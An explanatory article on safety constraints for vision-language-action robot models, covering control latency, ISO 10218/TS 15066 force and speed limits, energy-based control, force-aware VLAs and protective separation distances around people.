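# Safety constraints for robot foundation models that learn on physical hardware

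## What is a robot foundation model, and how can it cause harm?

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on data from many robots, tasks and places, then adapt to a particular machine and job. Most such models today are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images, the robot's joint readings and an instruction in ordinary language, and output robot actions. Conventional industrial robots repeat motions that an engineer programmed, usually with a fence between the arm and the workers. A VLA computes its motion from each new image, often with several billion learned parameters, so nobody can predict exactly where the arm will go. Developers also increasingly continue training the model on the robot it controls. Safety constraints are limits on what such a robot may do, during training as well as in use, such as how hard it may press, how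 close it may come to a person and which things it must not hit.

*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. Its builders started with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the web, and trained it further to output robot actions as text. The network's knowledge of objects and words carried over, to a useful degree, to moving those objects.

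### From a sentence to a moving arm

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, for example, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave the command "Put sponge into basket" to a Franka Panda, a research arm with a two-fingered gripper. One camera is mounted on the arm's wrist and another films the scene from outside. Each time the control program queries the VLA, it passes in both images, the arm's joint angles and the command.

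The VLA processes data in three stages, which *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes as common to modern designs. A visual encoder converts each image into a list of vectors, one for each small patch. A language backbone, which is a large language model, combines those vectors with the words of the instruction. An action decoder turns the result into numbers the robot can use, which in this case specify how far and in which direction to move the hand next and how wide to open the gripper.

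A robot's policy is the rule that chooses its next action from what it observes. Roboticists write the policy as a probability distribution, π(A | o). Here o is the images, the instruction and the joint readings, and A is an action chunk, a short sequence of H future actions (a₁, a₂, …) that the model outputs at once. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the program queries the model again with new images.

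None of these numbers can drive a motor directly, so a much simpler and faster program, the low-level controller, controls the motors. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, the VLA runs at 15 Hz (15 times a second) and the controller at 1,000 Hz, so the controller runs about 67 cycles for each VLA output. In each cycle, it reads the joint sensors, compares the arm's position with the commanded one and sets the motor torques to reduce the difference. The arm moves, the cameras record the changed scene, and the loop starts again.

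Many VLAs are slower than this. Kadam and Parsa collected the speeds that developers report, but warn against ranking them, since developers measured different things on different hardware. The largest version of RT-2 produced one to three outputs a second, and the first Gemini Robotics model, whose backbone runs in a data centre, needed about 250 milliseconds end to end. A robot hand moving at half a metre per second covers about 3 centimetres in 67 milliseconds and more than 12 in 250. If somebody's fingers enter its path just after the camera takes a picture, the VLA cannot respond until its processing delay has passed. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that the world keeps changing during computation, so a target that was right for the image may be wrong by the time the arm reaches it.

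Chunks lengthen the gap. GR00T N1, a humanoid model from the chip company NVIDIA, outputs 16 actions at a time and the robot executes them at 120 per second, so one chunk covers about 133 milliseconds. To avoid a pause after each chunk, developers often have the robot carry out one chunk while the model computes the next. This makes the motion smoother, but in Real-Time Chunking, a widely used version of this method, the actions due during that computation stay fixed whatever the cameras record.

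### Fine-tuning, and what it leaves out

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model for a particular task or robot, usually by imitation. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control, perhaps 50 or 200 times, while a computer records images and actions. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. It minimises −E[Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ)], where π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability the network assigns to the recorded action aₜ given the observation oₜ, the sum runs over the moments of a demonstration, and the average is over all demonstrations. The formula has no term for collisions, and it covers only recorded moments, so the robot's behaviour in other situations depends on how the network extrapolates.

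Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 200 demonstrations per task in which obstacles stood near the robot but never in its way. They then put obstacles of the same kinds on the direct path. Both policies collided in all 20 runs on each of two tasks, yet finished the task in 30 to 70 percent of those runs. With demonstrations that steer around an obstacle, π0.5 avoided collisions in 65 percent of sponge runs with familiar obstacles and 35 percent with unfamiliar ones. Demonstrations along curved and sideways paths with no obstacle present did better, at 80 and 50 percent. Some of that gain may come from paths that happen to miss the obstacle rather than from learning to avoid it.

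In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task itself and receives a reward, a number defined by the designers to measure how well it did. Training raises the expected total reward E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ], where γ is a little below 1 so that early success counts for more. In 2025, Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, applied a method called Recap to its π*0.6 model. Recap combined demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by experts, and trained the policy with an estimate of how much better than expected each action had turned out. Kadam and Parsa report that it more than doubled throughput on the hardest tasks and roughly halved failures. But a reward can also leave things out. Suppose it gives one point when the sponge lands in the basket. A run that knocks over a glass on the way gets the same point as a careful run, and if the straight line through the glass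 is quicker, γ makes the careless run's total slightly higher. The designers can deduct points for broken glass, but only if they anticipate the problem and the robot's sensors detect the breakage.

The web contains plenty about what happens to glasses, and models pretrained on it retain some of that knowledge. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* gives the example of a video of a child near an electrical outlet, in which Gemini Robotics 1.5 identifies the moment of danger. But a model that can describe a hazard may still fail to produce a motion that avoids it, and the two models that collided in every run also had web-pretrained backbones. Two tabletop tasks are weak evidence about newer and larger models, but they are enough to show that knowledge from the web does not automatically carry over to the robot's movements.

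### The current models

π0.5 dates from April 2025, and Physical Intelligence has since brought out π*0.6 and, in April 2026, π0.7. Under a scheme that Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced in October, outside developers can upload their own data, fine-tune the company's latest models and run them from the cloud on their own robots. Google DeepMind's newest is Gemini Robotics 2.5, released on 10 November 2026, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable VLA. NVIDIA's open GR00T line has reached N1.7. The company has also previewed an N2 of a different type, a world-action model, which predicts the coming camera images together with the actions. Open research models include Qwen-VLA and LingBot-VLA, both from 2026.

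The humanoid maker Figure published results for its Helix 2.5 in September. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that, according to the company, the robots completed 56 percent of household trials in 30 homes that were new to them. This is a large improvement on the 9 percent Figure reports for a model trained without its data on human behaviour, but the robots still failed to complete nearly half the trials.

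General-purpose language models that are not VLAs can now control robots too. Google's Gemini 4 models do this by writing and running control code. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a simulated household competition, used an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for 14 tasks. The agent could solve some that the team's fine-tuned π0.5 could not. The paper describes π0.5 as still a popular base for fine-tuning more than a year after its release. Safety measurements on π0.5 are therefore relevant to robots that people are building now, though the newest models may behave differently.

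### How a robot does damage

A moving arm can strike a person, and the injury depends on the arm's speed, its mass and the shape of whatever makes contact, including anything in the gripper. Clamping is worse than a blow in that the force continues, because a hand trapped between the gripper and a table top cannot move away. If the commanded position is below the hand, a controller that works by reducing the position error keeps pushing. Unless something limits the force, it pushes harder the further the target is from where the hand has stopped the arm.

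A robot can hurt someone without touching them, by dropping or spilling something. Gao and colleagues point out that an image may show an object's shape but leave uncertain its mass and friction, which largely determine whether a grip holds. A robot can also break the things it handles, or itself, for instance by driving its gripper into the table. A failed attempt may leave the robot in a position from which it cannot continue the original plan.

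Legged robots can fall, so stopping one in an emergency can itself be dangerous. An arm on a fixed base can usually just stop, but a humanoid that freezes mid-step may topple onto someone beside it. Its controller has to keep it balanced while its legs, waist and arms all move. The technology site SiliconANGLE reported that Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, controls a humanoid's whole body and can adjust its centre of gravity to make falls less likely.

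Li and colleagues stress that nobody can undo a physical action the way a moderator can delete harmful text. They add that errors compound. A slightly bad grasp at the start of a long task changes the state from which every later action begins.

### Safe sets, and constraints hard and soft

To enforce a limit, engineers must first express it mathematically. They describe the robot and its surroundings by a state x and choose a function h(x) that is positive within the limit and zero at it. The safe set is all states with h(x) ≥ 0. Huang and colleagues enclose the gripper in one imaginary ellipsoid and the obstacle in another, and base h on the separation between the two. The limit covers only what h includes, and this h has no term for the robot's elbow or for the tea in a cup that the gripper is carrying at a tilt.

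A hard constraint requires h(x) ≥ 0 at every moment of a run, where x is the state. A soft constraint limits violations on average or only penalizes them. If c is the number of collisions in a run, the soft constraint E[c] ≤ 0.01 allows an average of one collision per hundred runs. A penalty is looser still. If the reward is r − λc, where λ is the penalty per collision, the best policy may collide any number of times as long as the task reward it gains outweighs the penalties. A soft constraint might be enough when the robot could break a mug, but a hard one is preferable when it could injure a person's wrist. However, the hard constraint's guarantee applies to the true state, and the robot has only an estimate of that state from its cameras and joint sensors.

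A situation is out of distribution when it is unlike those in the training data, and a small change can be enough. Kadam and Parsa cite tests on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, in which the success rates of π0 and another VLA, OpenVLA, fell from above 90 percent to zero when testers moved objects slightly from their training positions. In separate tests, a new camera angle or a new starting pose for the arm cut success from about 95 percent to under 30 percent. Whether a state is in distribution doesn't determine whether it is in the safe set. An arm waving in empty air may be in a state unlike any in its data and do no harm, while pouring boiling water is dangerous even if the training data includes many examples of it.

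### Where a constraint can act

Suppose a wine glass now stands between the sponge and the basket. The developers can record demonstrations that go around glasses, or they can change the training objective so that collisions reduce the reward or count toward a fixed limit. Either change makes the policy more likely to avoid the glass, but nothing would stop the robot if the policy still steered it into the glass.

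A safety filter is a program that acts later, between the model and the motors. It checks each action and changes it only if the action would break a constraint. One common design, the control barrier function, limits how fast h may shrink, and the limit tightens as the robot nears the edge of the safe set. The filter needs the glass's position, which usually requires more cameras and computing. Li and colleagues warn about the delay this adds, because a correct decision can't prevent an impact that has already happened.

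The low-level controller runs a thousand times a second and can cap speed and torque on every cycle, whatever the VLA outputs. But it works from joint readings, which are not enough to tell a sponge from a thumb. A person with a stop button can tell them apart, and can also recognise problems that h does not cover. But people take a few tenths of a second to react, and in that time the hand in the earlier example travels 10 centimetres or more.

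Google DeepMind describes such measures as layers, any of which may stop a hazard before it causes an accident. A second layer adds less protection if it fails for the same reasons as the first. For example, if a VLA and a filter share a camera, both fail when a sleeve covers the lens. A torque limit in the controller still works because it doesn't use the camera image.

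## How hard may a robot touch a person, and what limits its force?

A torque limit works without a camera, but the right value depends on how much force a human body can take. Power and force limiting lets a robot touch people as long as force and pressure stay below set limits. The main alternative is to slow or stop the robot before it reaches anyone. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published force and pressure limits in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and in 2025 moved them into ISO 10218-2, its standard for robot installations. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compared the documents and found that the values had stayed the same, but measuring the forces and pressures of a contact had become a requirement.

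The 2025 standard also now applies the term "collaborative" only to applications, not to robots by themselves. An application includes the robot, its tool, the workpiece and the task (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*). This definition is hard to apply to a robot with a VLA, because its task can change with every instruction.

### Bumps and clamps

The ISO documents distinguish two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the robot bumps into a body part that is free to move away. In quasi-static contact, or clamping, it traps the body part against something and the force continues. Each body region has a force limit and a pressure limit, and the robot must stay within both. The pressure limit mainly protects against edges and corners. The force limit matters more for broad or padded surfaces, which can overload deeper tissue or knock someone over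 while the pressure on the skin stays low. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains this and reproduces the limits.

A robot may clamp a chest or a hand with at most 140 newtons (N), about the weight of 14 kilograms. For the face, the limit is 65 N. The limits are twice as high for a bump, except on the head and face.

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 spots on the bodies of 100 adults until it began to hurt. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three in four participants felt pain at or below it. The force limits have a weaker basis. According to DGUV, they come from a review of 180 publications, and below them even minor injuries should not occur. The doubling for bumps comes from two older papers.

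*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) calls ISO's force limits preliminary and proposes replacements based on tests with 112 volunteers. The researchers squeezed the volunteers slowly with one device and struck them with a pendulum at up to 1.25 metres per second, until they reported slight pain. The proposed limits for the breastbone are 80 N for clamping and 110 N for impact, where ISO allows 140 N and 280 N. For an impact on the fingertip, however, the proposed limit is 390 N, higher than ISO's 280 N. The proposed impact limits for blunt contact average 1.8 times the clamping limits, so ISO's factor of two is roughly right overall, but at the breastbone the ratio is only about 1.4.

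However, the two sets of numbers measure different things, because Behrens and colleagues looked for the onset of pain and ISO's force limits concern injury. They estimate from earlier experiments that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force at which pain starts. A 280 N bump on the chest would therefore probably hurt most adults but not injure them. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* is consistent with this. Its participants felt pain below the ISO limits but could bear forces above them, and very few of those who reached their maximum had even minor bruises. All the volunteers in Behrens and colleagues' study were of working age, so its results may not hold for children and frail people, who will also come into contact with home robots.

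### From a force limit to a speed limit

In a collision, the force peaks within milliseconds of contact. Engineers therefore convert the force limit into a speed limit, which the robot can stay under before it hits anyone. Zanella and colleagues reconstruct the calculation behind the ISO limits. The calculation treats the robot as a single mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k.

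The spring compresses until the robot and the body part move at the same speed. Total momentum stays the same, so that speed is v* = m_R·v/(m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy has meanwhile dropped from ½m_R·v² to ½(m_R + m_H)·v*². The difference simplifies to ½μv², where μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H) is called the reduced mass. That energy is now in the spring, and a spring that pushes back with force F holds F²/(2k). Setting the two equal gives the peak force:

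F = v·√(μk), and therefore v_max = F_max/√(μk).

Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg hits a person's chest. ISO gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, so μ = 10 × 40/50 = 8 kg and √(μk) is about 447. The 280 N limit then allows a top speed of 280/447, or 0.63 metres per second.

A chest against a wall can't recoil. This is the same as making m_H infinite, so μ rises to the robot's full 10 kg. The force limit also drops to 140 N, and together these changes lower the top speed to 0.28 metres per second. The table repeats both calculations for other body regions, using the ISO stiffnesses and masses listed in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023).

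| Body region | Force limit, clamp / bump (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Top speed, bump (m/s) | Top speed, clamp (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 / 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Chest | 140 / 280 | 25 | 40 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 / 320 | 40 | 2 | 1.24 | 0.25 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 / 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.36 | 0.16 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 / 440 | 50 | 75 | 0.66 | 0.31 |

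The difference is largest for the hand. A free hand is light, so the robot knocks it aside, but a hand lying on a table cannot move away. The ISO method only partly accounts for this, because it uses the lower force limit for clamping but keeps the body part's ordinary mass. For the hand, this gives a speed limit of 0.68 metres per second instead of 0.16. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the method may underestimate the danger in these cases, especially for hands, arms and the neck. Tabletop tasks constantly put hands next to hard surfaces, so the stricter calculation seems right for them.

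In the same model, the force peaks (π/2)·√(μ/k) seconds after contact begins, which is about 28 milliseconds for the chest in the example and 4 milliseconds for a free hand. A VLA running at 15 Hz is too slow to reduce the peak force once contact has begun. Even a 1,000 Hz controller gets only about four cycles before the force on a free hand peaks.

### What a tool, a load or a missing camera changes

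With a sharp object, the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit. At the breastbone, ISO allows 120 N per square centimetre for clamping and 240 for a bump. If a robot holds a screwdriver whose tip has an area of 0.1 square centimetres, the permitted force in a bump is only 24 N, and the top speed in the chest example drops from 0.63 to about 0.05 metres per second. Even that speed is doubtful, because the Mainz researchers used a probe 14 millimetres square with rounded edges. Their data are of little use for a narrow tip, and of no use for a blade that cuts before it hurts. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* quotes Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asking whether a force-limited robot handling a knife is an acceptable collaborative application.

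A heavy load raises the robot's effective mass, which ISO's rule of thumb estimates as half the mass of the moving parts plus the whole load. If the arm in the example picks up 10 kg, its effective mass doubles to 20 kg, and the top speed falls to 0.48 metres per second for a free chest and 0.20 for a clamped one. DGUV considers large, angular or heavy workpieces unsuitable for this kind of shared work.

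The rule of thumb is uncertain because the mass a person feels depends on the arm's posture and the blow's direction. Zanella and colleagues note that the rule usually overestimates this mass, which slows the robot needlessly, but underestimates it in some postures. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) says that the standard's method can lead to forces above the limits with heavy robots.

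All this applies only if the robot can identify which part of the body it might hit. Otherwise, its speed limit has to suit the worst case, which is hitting the face. For a Franka Panda without a gripper, Zanella and colleagues calculate that limit as 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if the robot might also clamp the person. At 0.10 metres per second, reaching half a metre across a table takes five seconds. A robot that could reliably detect that only an arm or a torso was in reach, with nothing behind it, could move more than ten times as fast. This creates a strong commercial reason to make the limit depend on cameras, but the limit is then only as reliable as the cameras.

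### Why a position is also a force

Most VLAs output positions or small movements, so when something blocks the arm, the force on it depends on how the low-level controller responds to the remaining position error.

Under impedance control, the arm behaves like a damped spring. The controller pushes with F = K(x_d − x) − D·ẋ, where x_d is the commanded position, x the actual position, ẋ the arm's velocity, K the stiffness and D the damping. If the VLA commands a point 4 centimetres inside an object and K is 1,000 newtons per metre, the arm comes to rest against the surface and presses with about 40 N. The same command produces 100 N at K = 2,500 and 16 N at K = 400.

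A model can therefore learn to press correctly without representing force, by imitating demonstrations in which the commanded point lay a certain distance inside the object. But this works only if the object is where it was in the demonstrations. If a table is 2 centimetres higher, an arm with K = 1,000 presses 20 N harder. On a stiff, position-controlled arm, an error of a few millimetres can trigger an emergency stop.

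Making the arm soft limits the force but makes it less accurate. A 10 N load pulls an arm with a stiffness of 400 N/m off target by 2.5 centimetres, which is too much for inserting a plug. A variable-stiffness controller keeps the arm soft where contact is likely and stiffens it where precision matters.

Softness also helps much more against clamping than against bumps. In a bump, the peak force comes mostly from the arm's moving mass, which lowering K does not change. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that uses the motors to make the arm respond as if it were lighter. In their simulations, this allows higher speeds under the ISO formula. On a real robot, the controller would have to act within the few milliseconds before the force peaks, so the benefit for a light body part like the hand is uncertain.

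### Torque limits and stopping on contact

A cap on motor torque is simpler, but the force it allows depends on the distance from the joint. A joint limited to 20 newton-metres can push with 40 N half a metre away and with 200 N 10 centimetres away. Someone who gets a finger caught near the robot's elbow therefore has much less protection than someone touching the gripper.

Many robots also stop when they detect a collision. The controller computes the torques or motor currents that the planned motion should need, given the arm's mass and posture, and compares them with the measured ones. A large difference means something is pushing on the arm. According to the 2024 safety framework, stopping mainly reduces the clamping force, because the first peak has often passed before the robot can react. The person may also remain stuck after the robot has stopped, so DGUV requires a way for trapped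 people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the arm's brakes.

The force threshold for stopping is harder to choose for a robot whose job involves contact. A robot that wipes a board with 40 N of force cannot be set to stop at 30 N. Any margin the designers add for normal variation in the task also increases the force the robot can apply to a person before it stops.

### Capping the energy a policy can inject

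Another approach limits energy. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) uses the spring model to calculate the most energy a body region may absorb, E = F²/(2k). This is 1.57 joules for a bump on the chest and 0.13 joules for a clamped hand. An energy tank is a counter in the control software that starts with a fixed budget. The controller subtracts the energy it puts into the arm's motion and can add no more when the budget runs out.

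*Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) gives a simple version for learned policies. In each cycle, the program calculates the power p that the policy's command would deliver (force times velocity), then multiplies the command by a factor γ between 0 and 1. γ may not exceed P_max/p or E/(p·Δt), where P_max is the power limit, E is the energy left in the tank and Δt is the length of the cycle. If the policy commands 50 N while the arm moves at 0.4 metres per second, p is 20 watts, and with a 10-watt limit the arm receives half the command. The rule doesn't depend on how the policy chose its command, so it can apply from the first random attempt in training. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) also uses the energy budget and the energy flow as training constraints, so that the policy learns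 to use less energy.

Variable stiffness needs such a cap because stiffening a loaded spring adds energy. If an arm sits 4 centimetres from its target and K jumps from 400 to 2,500 newtons per metre, the added energy is ½ × 2,100 × 0.04², or 1.68 joules, which is more than the allowance for the chest. *PaCo-VLA* (2026) addresses this for a VLA that sets the arm's stiffness, damping and apparent mass. The program clips each setting to a permitted range, then checks how much energy the change would add. If the energy tank holds too little, the program applies only part of the change.

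These methods make the robot passive, which means roughly that it cannot generate energy without bound. Passivity keeps the arm from shaking or bouncing against a surface with unknown properties. But Zanella and colleagues warn against equating it with safety. A tank that starts with a large energy budget still satisfies the mathematical definition, and the controller could release that budget in one hard blow. The budget therefore has to match a human limit, and the rate of release needs a limit too. The force also needs its own cap, because a motionless arm does no work however hard it pushes. In that case p is zero, and the formula for γ does not limit the force against a hand that the arm has already trapped.

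### VLAs that sense force

Several groups have added touch sensing to VLAs, usually with a wrist sensor that measures force and torque in three directions each. ForceVLA (2025), an early example that is now a standard baseline, extends π0, the predecessor of π0.5, with a set of small expert networks that combine the force readings with the images and instruction. It still outputs positions, though, so a slow model has to correct the force by changing the target position. Its successor, ForceVLA2 (2026), uses hybrid force-position control, in which the controller can regulate force in some directions and position in others.

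*CR-VLA-Force* (Mai, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) has the model predict the force as well. The system, also built on π0, outputs a chunk of 40 future actions once a second, and each action specifies a position, a gripper width and the force that should act on the arm. A controller outside the VLA handles the fast reaction to contact, running at 500 Hz and following both the position and the force. In each cycle it compares the latest force error with the previous one. It makes the arm softer if the error has grown and stiffer if the error has shrunk, keeping the stiffness between 400 and 2,500 newtons per metre.

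The model first learns the task from images and positions, then learns to use force in a second stage, because otherwise it tends to rely on the images and ignore the force sensor. Mai and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations for most tasks and 100 for inserting a plug.

In tests, the system controlled a UR5e arm from Universal Robots, which had to press an emergency stop button, insert a charging plug, open a window and wipe a whiteboard. Its average success rate was 89.2 percent over six test conditions with 24 or 25 trials each. ForceVLA averaged 73.2 percent, π0 with force readings added to its input 60.2 percent, plain π0 47.3 percent and π0.5 44.7 percent.

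In the whiteboard test, the demonstrations used a steady 40 N. The new system deviated from this by 5.5 percent on average, or about 2 N, and ForceVLA by 35.6 percent, or about 14 N. With the board 6 centimetres lower, the errors rose to 8.8 and 52.3 percent. π0 and π0.5 sometimes pressed with more than 75 N, which triggered the robot's protective stop.

Mai and colleagues also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. Without the fast controller, the error was 17.7 percent, half of ForceVLA's. With the controller, it was 7.9 percent at a constant low stiffness and 5.5 percent with varying stiffness. So most of the improvement comes from the better model and the fast controller, and a soft arm can achieve it without adjusting its stiffness.

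Other groups also use a faster loop to react to force. *FAVLA* (2026) splits the model into a slow part that interprets the scene and a fast part that revises the actions using the latest force readings. It reports 88.8 percent average success and lower peak forces than other force-aware VLAs. *FAWAM* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a world-action model to predict forces and corrects the motion when the sensor readings differ from the prediction. It reports success rates 36.25 percent higher than vision-only models and 21.25 percent higher than earlier force-aware ones. In *FR-VLA* (October 2026), the model uses the images and instruction to estimate how relevant force is at each moment. It had the highest mean success rate in tests with two robots.

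*FD-VLA* (2026) estimates force from images and the robot's own state instead of using a force sensor, which makes it cheaper to deploy. But the paper notes that contact forces are hard to infer from vision. This is especially hard when a person's hand is caught behind the gripper, out of the cameras' view.

### Protecting the task or the person

The force-aware VLAs with published results were tested on tasks and objects. Mai and colleagues' experiments did not put a person in the robot's way or use an instrument in place of a human hand. They describe their controller as limiting excessive contact forces, and it probably does make accidents milder. But the 40 N in the whiteboard test is the force that cleans a board. That force is harmless when an eraser spreads it over a palm, but it would produce 400 N per square centimetre through the screwdriver tip from the earlier example, which is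 more than the clamping limit for any part of the body. The 75 N at which the arm stopped is well below the limit for a hand but above the 65 N limit for a face.

A task needs the right force on average in a contact the robot expects, but protecting a person requires a maximum force that holds in every contact, including unexpected ones with the robot's elbow or the back of its gripper, which a wrist sensor may not register. A robot with an average force error of 5.5 percent can still produce a brief, dangerous peak. FAVLA's lower peak forces are more relevant to human safety, but they were also measured in contact with objects.

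Tests of human safety tend to omit contact force. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its safety benchmark for learned robot policies on ISO/TS 15066. The benchmark checks the robot's distance from people, its speed and whether it touches forbidden objects, but sets no limit on contact force.

Engineers test an installation to show that it stays within the human limits. They place a measuring device in the robot's path, with a spring and a pad about as stiff as the body part it represents. They then let the robot hit or clamp the device, and record force and pressure at least 1,000 times a second. According to DGUV, a few well-chosen contact points are usually enough if the designers have planned the robot's paths carefully. A robot controlled by a VLA has no fixed path, so engineers have no short list of points to choose from. DGUV also asks for new measurements when the program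 changes, and each round of fine-tuning changes the policy.

DGUV's guide offers a way around this, though it makes the robot slower. In the measurement, engineers may count only restraints that the robot enforces as safety functions, with electronics built so that a single fault does not disable them. They must switch off any other restraint or assume the highest force and speed the robot can reach. A VLA's learned gentleness is not a safety function, so it does not count. If the safety functions alone keep the robot within the limits for any motion the VLA might output, the result still holds after further training, as long as the tool, the load and the surroundings stay the same.

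## How close may a robot come to a person, and how does it know?

Some contact is too dangerous at any useful speed, for example when the gripper holds a blade, so the robot has to stop before it reaches anyone. The ISO method for this is speed and separation monitoring, which lets the robot run at full speed while nobody is near and slows it as a person approaches. The distance needed depends mostly on how long the robot takes to detect the person and brake, because the person keeps walking during that time.

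### The protective distance

Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, give the ISO formula for the smallest permitted gap:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the worst-case walking speed in ISO 13855, toward an arm that is moving toward them at 0.5 metres per second. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) gives a plausible reaction time of 0.15 seconds and braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, so the arm needs another 0.2 seconds to stop. The paper also includes a fixed reserve of 0.25 metres, which can stand in here for the last three terms.

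| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's movement while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.2) = 0.56 m |
| S_r | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 m |
| S_s | The robot's movement while it brakes | 0.5² / (2 × 2.5) = 0.05 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach in before the sensor registers it | 0.25 m for C, Z_d and Z_r together |
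| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | |

The total is about 0.94 metres, and the person's own movement accounts for 60 percent of it. Slowing the arm therefore helps only up to a point. Solving the formula for the arm's speed gives

v = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − v_h,

where v_h is the person's speed, a the braking rate, T the reaction time, S the current distance and C the whole reserve. The arm in the example may move at 1.4 metres per second when the person is 2 metres away and at 0.5 when they are 0.94 metres away. Within 0.49 metres it may not move at all.

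Zhang and colleagues assume a hand approaching at 0.8 metres per second and an arm moving at 0.3, and calculate a minimum distance of 0.35 metres. They allow 0.08 seconds for the reaction, but their camera system updates the hand's position only every 0.1 seconds. Waiting for one more update would add 11 centimetres to the distance. In their experiments, an arm was programmed to hold its position over the middle of a table while people placed blocks there, and the control program used simulated springs to push the arm away from approaching hands. Each run lasted more than a minute. With the weakest springs, the arm spent an average of 4.6 seconds per run closer than 0.35 metres to a hand, and with the strongest it still spent half a second. The stronger springs helped less with participants who moved fast, so an arm that moves away from hands still needs a large enough distance.

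### If only the VLA watches for people

Suppose the robot's only sensors for people are the cameras that feed its VLA, and it carries out eight actions at 15 per second between queries. Somebody who steps into view just after one query stays undetected until the next, up to 0.53 seconds later. In that time the person covers 0.85 metres and the arm another 0.27, so the protective distance grows from 0.94 to about 2.1 metres. The table shows the same calculation for two of the chunk lengths described earlier.

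| How the robot detects the person | Longest added wait (s) | Distance needed at 0.5 m/s (m) | Distance within which the arm must be still (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sensor | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| VLA, 16 actions at 120 per second | 0.13 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| VLA, 8 actions at 15 per second | 0.53 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| VLA, one chunk per second | 1.00 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

The model's computing time adds to the required distance. The first Gemini Robotics model needed a quarter of a second, which would add another half metre. With eight actions per query, the arm would have to stand still whenever anyone was within 1.3 metres, which is further than many tabletop arms can reach. The robot could then never work while a person sat at the same table.

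All this also assumes that the VLA would stop once the person appeared in its images, which ordinary fine-tuning does not ensure. Detecting people therefore needs a separate sensor with a direct route to the motors, and its stop signal has to interrupt a chunk that the robot is already executing. A fast sensor that only fed its readings into the VLA would save no time, because the robot would still wait for the next query before responding.

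*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj et al., 2026) describes two industrial cells in which a horizontally mounted laser scanner monitors the floor around the robot. The robot stops when somebody enters the inner zone, or protective field. In the surrounding warning field, the permitted speed rises linearly from zero at the inner edge to normal speed at the outer edge. The scanner measures the distance to whatever is there, so it does not have to recognise a person. The same arrangement would work for an arm controlled by a VLA.

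### Fewer stops from better predictions

The drawback is that the robot spends much of its time waiting. Parma and colleagues simulated 15,000 seconds (just over four hours) of a pick-and-place task, with recorded human movements played back beside the robot. Under a standard industrial controller, which assumes that the person is always walking toward the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the robot completed 41 laps of the task and averaged 15 percent of its intended speed.

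Their alternative, a control barrier function, uses the person's measured speed and acceleration. Its safety margin is h = d_min − C, where C is the 0.25-metre reserve and d_min is the smallest distance there would be between robot and person if the robot began an emergency stop now. The program calculates d_min on the assumption that the robot continues at its present speed for the reaction time and then brakes evenly, while the person keeps their present acceleration. The gap can be smallest only at the start, at the end, or when it stops shrinking, so the program needs to check only a few instants. It does this for many pairs of points on the two bodies, 500 times a second.

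Predicting that a person will stand still lets the arm move faster near them. When someone is standing 0.6 metres away, the standard rule assumes they are walking toward the example arm and limits it to 0.13 metres per second. If they stay still, the arm can move toward them at 1.0 metres per second and still stop with 0.25 metres to spare. But stopping from that speed takes 0.55 seconds, and if the person steps forward just after the measurement, the arm can only brake as hard as its motors allow. ISO's fixed walking speed slows the arm more than necessary when the person stands still, but it accounts for a person who suddenly starts walking.

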